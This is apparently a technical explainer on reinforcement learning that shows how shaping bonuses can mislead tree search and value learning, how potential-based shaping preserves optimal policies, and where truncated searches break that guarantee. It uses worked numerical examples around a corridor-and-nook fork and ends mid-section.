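# Shaped rewards, tree search and offline value learning: how misleading rewards steer planning, and when learned values resist

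## Rewards, values, planning and recorded experience

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making a series of decisions using numerical feedback. An agent, such as a board game program or a robot arm's controller, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and observes the next state. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, which sometimes means giving up reward now for more later.

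The reward for what a designer wants often arrives too rarely for an agent to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning considerably, but it can also lead the agent away from the task. How easily that happens depends partly on how the agent uses rewards to make decisions. It may search ahead through imagined sequences of actions or use estimates of long-run value learned from recorded experience.

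### Decision processes and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Each step of interaction produces one transition, consisting of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

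The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, a reward of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the run stops at the next step. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent maximises only the immediate reward.

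The examples below use $\gamma = 0.9$. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on then add up to 10, so a reward of 1 on every step forever has the same value as a single immediate reward of 10. Small repeated rewards can therefore outweigh a fairly large one-time reward, and this is the source of most problems with shaping bonuses.

### Values and the Bellman equation

A value function gives the return an agent can expect. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The best achievable values, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equations:

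$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s, a)$$

$$Q^*(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Once $Q^*$ is known, the agent can act well without planning ahead by taking the action with the highest value in each state, because those values already account for future rewards.

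The equation can also be used to compute these values. Value iteration starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as Murphy explains. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that guarantees a tenfold cut in the error after 22 sweeps, and higher discount factors need many more sweeps for the same guarantee. Updating a state's estimate from the estimate for the next state is called bootstrapping. It lets information about a distant reward spread backwards one state at a time, so the agent never has to replay the whole route.

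### Planning from a model, learning from a record

A model predicts the next state and the reward for any state and action. It can be exact, like the rules of chess, or approximate, like a neural network trained on past experience. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of using a model. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates forward from its current state, estimates what each action would lead to, picks one, and usually discards the estimates. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to keep improving a stored value function, so it can choose an action with a quick lookup. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero, a game-playing system that learns its own model, among the notable decision-time planners.

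Planning at decision time is attractive because, as Murphy points out, a designer can train a model on data without rewards and then use it to pursue any reward specified later. A full forward search to depth $d$ takes on the order of $(|\mathcal{S}| \times |\mathcal{A}|)^d$ operations, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, so practical planners explore only part of the tree. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which MuZero uses, samples promising sequences instead of trying them all. Planners also stop early and add a leaf value, an estimate of all the reward beyond the end of the simulated path. A good leaf value can make a shallow search behave like a deep one. If the leaf value is zero or badly wrong, the search's only useful information is the rewards within its depth.

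An agent can also base its decisions on a record of past experience. Many agents store their transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Q-learning, which moves $Q(s, a)$ towards the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate for the next state, can use transitions from any source, including older versions of the agent or a human demonstrator. In offline value learning, the replay data are fixed, so the agent cannot test what would have happened had it acted differently. The data's coverage, meaning which states and actions they contain, therefore limits what the agent can learn.

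Planning and learning from recorded experience overlap more than they seem to. Alver and Precup treat a replay buffer as a model that stores experience instead of compressing it into parameters. In their comparison, background planning did better than decision-time planning when both took their classical forms, while modern decision-time planners did as well or better. But they scored the planners on the same reward the planners optimized, so their result doesn't show what happens when a designer's bonus makes the two rewards differ.

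### Why designers add bonuses

The task reward is the reward that expresses what the designer wants, and it is the standard for judging the agent's behaviour. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, surveys the reasons it is often hard to learn from. It may be sparse, as when a robot scores only after it has reached for, grasped and placed an object. It may come so late that it is unclear which action produced it. Or it may be coarse, a single grade for a whole run that doesn't show which decisions were good. An agent that starts out acting more or less at random may never receive a nonzero reward.

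Designers add a shaping bonus, usually written $F$, to the task reward $R$. The agent maximises the shaped reward $R + F$, but its performance is still measured by $R$ alone. Many bonuses simply reward particular events. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) cites the rewards built into Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, as an example. It also acknowledges the risk that the added signal will change which behaviour is optimal. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, back off and touch it again instead of trying to win.

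In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a toy version of the problem. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, the goal has a reward of 100, and rewards are not discounted. If each step in the right direction also receives a bonus of 3, a step forward yields 2 and a step back yields −1. Each round trip therefore adds 1 to the total, and enough round trips will exceed any reward at the goal.

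The slides present a result from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traced such bugs to bonuses that are not the discounted difference in a score between successive states. Bonuses of that form leave the optimal policy unchanged, but designers often use others, including a flat bonus on every step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, identifies repeated per-step bonuses as especially troublesome where episodes can end, because the agent can collect more reward by delaying the end.

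### Two failures at one fork

An agent optimising a shaped reward can behave wrongly for two different reasons, and fixing one may not fix the other.

The shaped reward $R+F$ may have the wrong optimum. The expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ is $J_R(\pi)$. The shaped reward is misspecified if the policies that maximise $J_{R+F}$ fall short of the best achievable $J_R$. Perfectly optimising a misspecified reward would therefore produce a policy that fails at the task.

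Even when every policy that maximises $J_{R+F}$ also maximises $J_R$, a method with limited depth, time or data may return a suboptimal policy. A common cause is misleading early rewards, which make a worse route look better at first without changing which route is best overall. Murphy similarly separates reward functions that fail to capture what the user wanted from correct ones that are hard to optimise.

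A small example shows both. An agent stands at a fork and cannot turn back once it has chosen. The right-hand corridor pays nothing for four steps and 10 on the fifth, and then the episode ends. The left-hand nook has no task reward whatever, but a designer has put a bonus $b$ there, which the agent collects on entering and on every step afterwards, forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the two choices are worth

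$$Q^*(\text{fork}, \text{right}) = 0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.561$$

$$Q^*(\text{fork}, \text{left}) = b + 0.9b + 0.81b + \dots = 10b$$

Under the task reward alone, right is worth 6.561 and left is worth 0, so right is always the correct choice. With $b = 0.5$, the nook is worth 5 under the shaped reward, so right is still preferred. With $b = 1$, the nook is worth 10, so the shaped reward favors left and is misspecified. The preference switches at $b = 0.656$, less than a fifteenth of the prize at the end of the corridor. If the agent received the bonus only once, on entry, the bonus would have to exceed 6.561 to change the preference.

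The threshold also depends on the discount factor, and making an agent more far-sighted does not protect it against a bonus that never runs out. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the corridor is worth about 9.61 and the nook $100b$, so any bonus above 0.096 makes the nook optimal, and $b = 0.5$ is no longer harmless.

Suppose now that the agent plans by adding up discounted rewards a fixed number of steps ahead and counts everything beyond as zero:

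| Steps looked ahead | Right corridor | Left nook, b = 0.5 | Left nook, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.720 | 3.439 |
| 5 | 6.561 | 2.048 | 4.095 |
| 10 | 6.561 | 3.257 | 6.513 |
| 11 | 6.561 | 3.431 | 6.862 |
| No limit | 6.561 | 5 | 10 |

At $b = 0.5$, a four-step search wrongly goes left even though the shaped reward's optimum is correct, while searches of five or more steps go right. At $b = 1$, the four-step search goes left, searches of five to ten steps go right, and searches of eleven or more steps go left again. The searches of five to ten steps do well at the task only because they are too shallow to add up the whole bonus. Extra computation fixes a search that misses the reward's optimum, but when the reward is misspecified, it can also turn success at the task into failure.

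The same fork can be recorded as seven transitions, with five along the corridor, one into the nook and one for staying there. Bootstrapping carries the final reward of 10 back along the corridor as 9, 8.1, 7.29 and, at the fork, 6.561. The nook's value solves $V = b + 0.9V$, which again gives $10b$. A learner that repeats its updates on these records until the values converge will go right at $b = 0.5$ and left at $b = 1$, as an unlimited search would. If it starts from zero and stops after four sweeps, its values at the fork equal those of the four-step search, so it makes the same mistake. If the transition with the corridor's reward is missing from the records, the learner cannot recover the 10, however many sweeps it makes.

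On a problem this small, then, search and value learning reach the same correct answers and can make the same mistakes. On larger problems, both must approximate. A search cuts off or samples its paths, and a value learner generalises from incomplete data, so their answers can differ. Given the same rewards and experience, which goes wrong more easily?

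## How tree search adds up rewards along a path

The fork offers only two routes, so a planner can add up the rewards along both in full, but an Atari game with 18 joystick actions has almost 1.9 million action sequences of five steps. Monte Carlo tree search samples a small share of such sequences and uses the rewards it has added up so far to choose which ones to sample next. A shaping bonus can therefore both distort the sums and steer the search away from the evidence that would correct them.

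### One simulation

MCTS runs tens or hundreds of simulations before each real move. Each simulation moves down a tree of states from the current one, adds a new state at the bottom, estimates that state's value, and passes the result back up the tree.

A selection rule picks the action to follow at each state already in the tree. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, borrowed theirs from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each action is a machine, and its payoff is the discounted reward from there to the end of the simulation. Their algorithm, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), follows the action with the highest

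$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return of the earlier simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the action was used there, and $c$ sets the strength of exploration. The second term grows slowly while an action goes unused and shrinks each time the search uses it, so UCT never permanently stops trying an action.

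MuZero and its predecessor AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, use a variant called PUCT. It includes a prior $P(s,a)$, the probability that a trained policy network gives to the action:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, in which $c$ rises slowly with the number of visits. MuZero runs 50 simulations per move on Atari, so $c$ stays at about 1.25 there.

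Expansion happens when the walk reaches an action whose result is not yet in the tree. The model predicts the reward and the next state, and the search stores both. Classic UCT then plays on, usually with random actions, to the end of the game or to a fixed depth. MuZero skips this playout and takes the leaf value $v$ from its value network.

The last step is the backup. If the leaf lies $l$ steps below the root, the action taken from the state $k$ steps down receives the return

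$$G_k = r_{k+1} + \gamma r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r_l + \gamma^{l-k} v_l$$

where each $r$ is a predicted reward. The search folds this number into the action's running average and adds one to its count:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N Q + G_k}{N+1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N+1$$

A simulation that enters the nook at $b = 0.5$ and stops after three steps therefore backs up $0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.729v = 1.355 + 0.729v$, where $v$ is the leaf value.

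Many game programs use a simpler backup, which Vodopivec, Samothrakis and Šter (2017) describe in *On Monte Carlo Tree Search and Reinforcement Learning*. These programs skip discounting and credit every state on the path with the simulation's total reward, including rewards received before the agent reached that state. In a deterministic tree, including the earlier rewards doesn't change how the actions at a state compare, because those rewards are the same in every simulation through that state.

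Once the simulations run out, UCT returns the action with the highest average. MuZero draws an action at random, favouring those with more visits.

### Where a shaping bonus enters

A designer who gives the planner a shaped reward replaces every $r$ in the backup with $R + F$. The return becomes

$$G_k = \sum_{i=k+1}^{l}\gamma^{i-k-1} R_i \;+\; \sum_{i=k+1}^{l}\gamma^{i-k-1} F_i \;+\; \gamma^{l-k} v_l$$

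The search stores only the average of this total, so it cannot separate the bonus from progress on the task afterwards.

The selection rule then uses this average. A bonus raises an action's $Q$, so more simulations follow that action and more of the tree grows beneath it. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a reward bonus from UCT's exploration bonus. The exploration bonus fades as the search revisits an action, whereas the reward bonus stays in the average. MuZero's selection rule can amplify a small reward bonus because it rescales $Q$ so that the lowest average in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the averages in a tree are all either 0 or 0.01, an action with an average of 0.01 is rescaled to 1.

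Visit counts carry a bonus's effect into later searches. AlphaZero and MuZero train the policy network to reproduce the share of simulations that each action received, and the network then supplies the prior for later searches. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that these shares approximate the policy that maximises the expected $Q$ minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty weakens roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations. With few simulations the prior still weighs heavily, so a preference that a bonus created in past searches persists. Grill and colleagues also note that when the search finds a valuable new leaf, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it.

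The search also shapes the data the agent collects. MuZero acts on its search results, stores what happens in a replay buffer, and uses this data to train its predictions of rewards, values and policies. On Atari, its target for a state's value is the discounted sum of the next ten observed rewards plus the search's estimate for the state after them. A bonus in the observed rewards therefore ends up in the leaf values too. MuZero can also rerun its search on stored states to refresh the policy targets. *ReZero* (Xuan, Niu and colleagues, 2024) speeds this up by working backwards through each recorded run and reusing the value just found for the following state. If the stored rewards contain a bonus, it will influence the fresh targets as well.

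These training effects are large. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched off parts of MuZero's search on eight tasks, scoring a random policy as 0% and full MuZero as 100%. An agent that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and acted without search, reached a median of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to compute the targets raised this to 68.5%, and using search only to collect data raised it to 66.7%. Using search for both gave 90.3%, and search at test time added the remaining tenth or so. Hamrick and colleagues did not test misleading bonuses, but if the proportions carry over, a misleading bonus does most of its damage through training.

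A helpful bonus can affect the search in the same ways. Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to produce bonuses for UCT that raise the actual game score. The bonuses significantly improved UCT on 18 of 25 Atari games. On 15 of those 18, they also helped more than using a similar amount of extra computation for a deeper or wider search. In Q\*bert, where the character can fall off a pyramid, the score doesn't change during the fall, and the loss of a life comes many steps later. The learned bonus penalised the step over the edge. These bonuses helped because they were trained to increase the task reward, which handwritten bonuses are often never checked against.

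### Three approximations in UCT

In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) identify three approximations that make UCT's estimates differ from the true values: limited depth, sampling variance and what they call search control bias.

Limited depth affects even an exhaustive search, one that tries every path. Take the fork with $b = 0.5$ and no leaf values. At depth 3 the scores are

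$$\text{left} = 0.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.355, \qquad \text{right} = 0$$

The search stops short of the only reward in the corridor. At depth 5 it reaches the prize, and moving right scores 6.561 against 2.048, as in the earlier table. A search can also reach further by taking several actions in a single jump. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *OptionZero*, training a network to predict the discounted sum of rewards over each jump. On 26 Atari games, jumps of up to three actions raised the mean score from 923% to 1,054%, on a scale where human play is 100%.

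Sampling variance arises when outcomes are random. Suppose the corridor's prize were 20 half the time and 0 otherwise. Going right would still be worth 6.561 on average, but a single simulation would return either 13.122 or 0. The nook's bonus is the same every time. After a simulation to the right returns 0, the selection rule sends the next simulations left, so the estimate for going right stays too low for lack of new samples.

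Search control bias remains even without randomness in the environment. Early simulations choose their later actions with little information, and UCT averages the results into the value of the action that led there. An exhaustive search would value that action by its best continuation alone. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give an example. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. Right is the better move, but averaging the two endings gives −0.5, which makes left look better. Their algorithm gives more weight to actions with higher estimates before it passes a value up the tree, and here it values right at about 1.98.

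Backing up the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to give a value that is too high. When Kocsis and Szepesvári tried a version of this on random game trees, it chose the wrong move more often than plain Monte Carlo sampling at the search lengths they tested.

### Following UCT by hand

In the original fork, every simulation down the corridor gives the same return, so averaging does no harm. If each of the corridor's four cells also had a side door through which the agent could leave with nothing, the best route and its value would stay the same. But a simulation that turns right and then acts at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four doors and reaching the prize, so its average return would be only 0.41.

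Let UCT search this version to a depth of five, with $b = 0.5$, $c = 1$ and no leaf values. It tries each action once before applying the formula, adds one state to the tree per simulation, and acts at random beyond the tree. Suppose the first simulation goes right and leaves through a door:

| Simulation | Score for left | Score for right | Choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | right | 0 |
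| 2 | untried | tried once | left | 2.048 |
| 3 | 2.880 | 0.833 | left | 2.048 |
| 4 | 2.789 | 1.048 | left | 2.048 |
| 5 | 2.727 | 1.177 | left | 2.048 |
| … | … | … | left | 2.048 |
| 148 | 2.232 | 2.234 | right | usually 0 |

The score for right rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of simulations, and doesn't overtake the score for left until simulation 148. So in 15 runs out of 16, a search with a budget of 100 simulations visits the nook 99 times and the corridor once, and the agent goes left. An exhaustive search of the same depth goes right. If simulation 148 also returns nothing, UCT doesn't try the corridor again until about simulation 6,000.

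Without the bonus, both actions would average zero, so UCT would alternate between them. Inside the corridor, it would alternate between the doors and the way ahead, and it would find the prize within 62 simulations. The bonus of 0.5 keeps the search from finding the best route, even though it is too small to change which route is best.

A larger exploration constant makes the search go right sooner, on the fourth simulation at $c = 10$. Kocsis and Szepesvári scale the exploration term to the largest possible return in their convergence proof, and under that condition the probability of a wrong choice falls to zero as simulations accumulate. But more exploration also adds more returns from bad actions to the averages, and lower bounds for UCT show that convergence can take extremely long.

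With PUCT, past training can lengthen the delay. After one visit with a return of zero, an action with prior $P$ gets its next visit after roughly $(2\Delta / cP)^2$ simulations, where $\Delta$ is the other action's lead in average return. Here $\Delta$ is 2.048, so with unscaled returns, $c = 1$ and equal priors, the wait is about 70 simulations. If training on earlier visit counts has cut the prior for right to 0.1, the wait is about 1,700 simulations.

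### What an accurate leaf value repairs

In an exhaustive search, exact leaf values remove the depth error completely. After three steps in the original corridor, the prize is two steps away and the state is worth 9. The nook is worth 5 at any time. A three-step search then gives

$$\text{right} = 0.729 \times 9 = 6.561, \qquad \text{left} = 1.355 + 0.729 \times 5 = 5$$

which are the true values under the shaped reward. The leaf values needn't be perfect. In a test on a sailing problem, Kocsis and Szepesvári corrupted theirs by up to 10% at random. In the fork, even if errors of that size lowered the corridor's leaf value and raised the nook's, right would still lead by 5.90 to 5.36.

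Exact leaf values don't correct the averaging higher up in the tree. If the side doors are put back and UCT is given exact leaf values, every simulation into the nook returns 5. A one-step search has no doors to pass, so turning right returns 6.561 and the search chooses it. In a three-step search, a simulation that acts at random after turning right must pass two doors, and its average return is 1.64. In a five-step search, the average is 0.41. Early in the search, looking further ahead therefore makes the estimate worse.

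Sorg and colleagues found this pattern in experiments. Their agents crossed five-by-five mazes with eight pits, earning a reward of 1 at the goal and returning to the start after falling into a pit. UCT ran 100 simulations per move, and moves never failed, which ruled out sampling variance. Without leaf values, agents did better searching 15 steps ahead than five, but with exact leaf values they did better searching five. At five steps, leaf values tuned to improve the agent's results beat the exact ones, so the true value of a state is not always the most useful leaf value for a flawed search.

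Learned leaf values add errors of their own. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents a perfect simulator, and performance collapsed when they replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which expands actions regardless of their prior probability under the policy. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, trying each action once and taking the one with the highest value did substantially worse than following the policy network with no search. They suspect that the value network is least accurate for actions with low priors. If so, a bonus that keeps an agent out of the corridor during training also leaves it with unreliable leaf values there.

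An accurate leaf value can also make a misspecified reward more harmful. At $b = 1$, an exhaustive search with exact leaf values scores left at 10 and right at 6.561 at every depth, so it always goes left, even at depths of five to ten steps, where a search without leaf values goes right.

In the maze experiments, agents that instead learned an unrestricted reward function behaved close to optimally at every depth tested. Such a function can compensate for errors high in the tree because it can change the return at any step along a path, whereas a leaf value changes it only at the end. Sorg and colleagues prove that a potential-based bonus is equivalent to a leaf value, so it has the same limitation.

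## Potential-based shaping and what a limited search does to its guarantee

Potential-based shaping is the standard safeguard against bonuses that lead an agent away from its task. The designer gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and at each step the agent receives the discounted change in that score:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's bicycle example, a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal made the total reward for riding back and forth positive. If $\Phi$ instead rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and rewards are still undiscounted, a step forward yields 2 and a step back yields −4. A round trip then loses 2, the same as with no bonus.

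Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a potential-based bonus never changes which policies are optimal. But the guarantee applies to the return over an entire run, and a planner that stops searching after a few steps counts only the rewards from those steps.

### The theorem and its proof

If $F$ has the form above for some function $\Phi$, the shaped reward $R + F$ has exactly the same optimal policies as $R$ in any decision process with finitely many states, a discount factor below 1 and no time limit. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more. The potential of that state should be zero.

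Ng, Harada and Russell proved this from the Bellman equation. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for $Q^*(s,a)$ turns it into the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ as its solution. Adding up the bonuses along a run leads to the same result, and it also shows what happens when the run is cut short. Over the first $H$ steps of any run, the discounted bonuses add up to

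$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because arriving in $s_t$ adds $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ and leaving it subtracts the same amount. As $H$ grows, $\gamma^H$ shrinks to zero while $\Phi(s_H)$ stays bounded, so the total bonus over a complete run is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent is already in $s_0$ when it chooses a policy, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

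The values under the shaped reward are therefore $V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$ and $Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for every policy $\pi$. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the task reward.

The cancellation depends on the $\gamma$ inside $F$, which is easy to forget. Suppose a designer used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent moved back and forth between two states with potentials 0 and 5. Each round trip would earn $5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the agent could repeat it forever. With the correct formula, the step up earns 4.5 and the step down earns −5, discounted to −4.5, so the total is zero.

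A potential can also depend on the action, as $\Phi(s,a)$. The shift then differs between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its learned values before comparing them.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that a bonus must have this form to be safe in every task. For any bonus without it, one can construct transition probabilities and a task reward for which the bonus leads to the wrong policy, though the same bonus may be harmless in a particular task. For example, no potential produces the flat bonus of 0.5 in the nook, because that bonus raises the value of going left by 5 and leaves the value of going right unchanged, yet right remains the better choice at $\gamma = 0.9$. Müller and Kudenko (2025) likewise state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that other bonuses are safe only under assumptions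 about the task's rewards and transitions.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what goes wrong without constructing a counterexample. Let $\lambda(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A bonus adds

$$\sum_{s,a,s'} \lambda(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,F(s,a,s')$$

to the policy's return. If $F$ comes from a potential, this reduces to $-\sum_s \mu(s)\Phi(s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The policy has dropped out of the expression. With other bonuses it generally stays in, unless the designer fits $F$ to the transition probabilities of one particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

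### A potential as a first guess

A potential has the same effect on a learner as a set of starting estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners, one that receives the potential-based bonus and one that receives no bonus but starts with Q-values higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state. Given the same sequence of experiences, both change their Q-values by the same amount at every update.

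Each update depends on an error, which is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. The bonus adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to this error directly. The raised starting values add the same amount, because they add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ through the next state's estimate and subtract $\Phi(s)$ through the current one. The two learners' Q-values therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. Most learners choose actions by the differences between Q-values, so the two also behave identically.

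Suppose we remove the flat bonus $b$ and give the nook in the fork a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. A Q-learner with this potential behaves like one that starts with an estimate of 5 for the nook. Each full update for staying there multiplies the estimate by 0.9, giving 4.5, then 4.05, so with enough experience the estimate approaches the true value of zero.

How much experience a learner needs depends on its initial Q-values. Wiewiora points out that if they are too low, the learner may need exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time. Even a perfect potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko used the exact optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned fast when its Q-values started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Under this potential, the best action in each state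 has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action has a negative one. If the Q-values start at 1, trying even the best action lowers its estimate at first, so the agent has to try every action. If they start at −1, trying a poor action can raise its estimate, and the agent then repeats it.

Wiewiora's equivalence holds only for a fixed potential. If the potential changes during learning, the optimal policy stays the same, but no set of starting values reproduces the effect of shaping.

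### What happens when an episode ends

The telescoping sum ends with the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which shrinks to zero if the episode runs forever, but many real episodes stop, which can leave it nonzero. Grześ gives an example with two exits from one state. Exit A has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, exit B has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. B is better under the task reward, but the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for A and $100 + 10\gamma$ for B, so the agent takes the wrong exit whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

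The remedy is to set $\Phi$ to zero in whichever state ends the episode. The last step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from the potential along the way. A state that ends one episode can keep its normal potential when it occurs midway through another. Withholding only the final step's bonus, as Grześ once proposed, doesn't work because it leaves $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})$ in the total, and the states just before the exits can also differ in potential.

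This rule also explains why a flat bonus $c$ on every step is safe in a task that never ends but risky in one that does. Müller and Kudenko note that such a bonus is equivalent to a constant potential of $c/(\gamma - 1)$, which is $-10c$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. When the episode ends, the potential should rise to zero, which would require a final bonus of $10c$, but the flat bonus adds only $c$. In the fork, a flat bonus on every step in both directions is worth $10c$ on the left but only $4.095c$ on the right, where the episode ends after five steps. Any $c$ above 1.11 therefore makes left the better choice.

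Planning can also stop before the task ends, as it does in R-max, a learner that plans with a model of the transitions it has sampled. R-max treats any action it has not sampled often enough as leading to an imaginary state of the highest possible value, and it stops planning there. Grześ shows that the potentials of familiar states cancel, leaving only the potential of the unfamiliar state at the end of the plan to influence where R-max explores.

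### Cutting a search short

A tree search stops somewhere on every simulated path. After $H$ steps, the shaped return of a path is its task return plus

$$\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The second term is the same for every path, but the first depends on where the path ends. Sorg and colleagues show in their first lemma that, for any function $L$ of the state, using $L$ as a potential gives each path the same return as adding $L$ as a leaf value, minus the constant $L(s_0)$. So a truncated search treats a potential as an estimate of all the reward beyond its horizon, whether or not the designer meant it as one.

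In exhaustive search and in UCT, the two versions also lead to the same choices. Partway down UCT's tree, the potential shifts every action's average at a state by $-\Phi(s)$, so the shift cancels when the selection rule compares them. MuZero's selection rule does not preserve the equivalence exactly, because it rescales averages by their range across the whole tree. The shifts can widen that range, which shrinks the differences between actions relative to the exploration term.

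The fork with a potential of 5 in the nook shows the damage. Entering the nook yields $0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$. Every later step there yields $0.9 \times 5 - 5 = -0.5$, and over an endless stay these losses cancel the gain exactly. A search that stops early counts the whole gain and only some of the losses:

| Steps looked ahead | Left nook, Φ = 5 | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.500 | 0 |
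| 3 | 3.645 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.281 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.952 | 6.561 |
| 10 | 1.743 | 6.561 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.561 |

Without the potential, a search of up to four steps would score both directions at zero and choose between them at random. Adding the potential makes it consistently choose the wrong direction, even though the potential satisfies every condition of the theorem.

Searching deeper eventually helps with a potential, because the error it causes shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each further step. This is not true of every bonus. The total from the nook's flat bonus of 1 grew with depth until it overtook the corridor's prize at eleven steps. But no fixed depth is enough for every potential. A five-step search goes left if the nook's potential exceeds 11.1, and with a potential of 1,000 the search must look 48 steps ahead to go right.

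For UCT, searching to the prize's depth is not enough. In the earlier example with side doors, every simulation into the nook now returns 2.952. After one failed simulation to the right, UCT does not try the corridor again until about simulation 7,500, compared with simulation 148 under the flat bonus of 0.5.

Grześ recommends applying the rule for episode endings to the search itself, with a zero potential wherever a trajectory stops, including at UCT's cut-offs. In a three-step search of the fork, the left path then scores $4.5 - 0.45 - 0.81 \times 5 = 0$, the same as the right path. The potential can then neither mislead nor guide the search, because it influenced the choice only through the end term. Grześ acknowledges that shaping a planner requires a nonzero potential at the end.

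Correct leaf values are the better repair. Under the shaped reward, a state is worth $V - \Phi$, so the nook's leaf value is −5, and the corridor state three steps along has a leaf value of 9. An exhaustive three-step search gives

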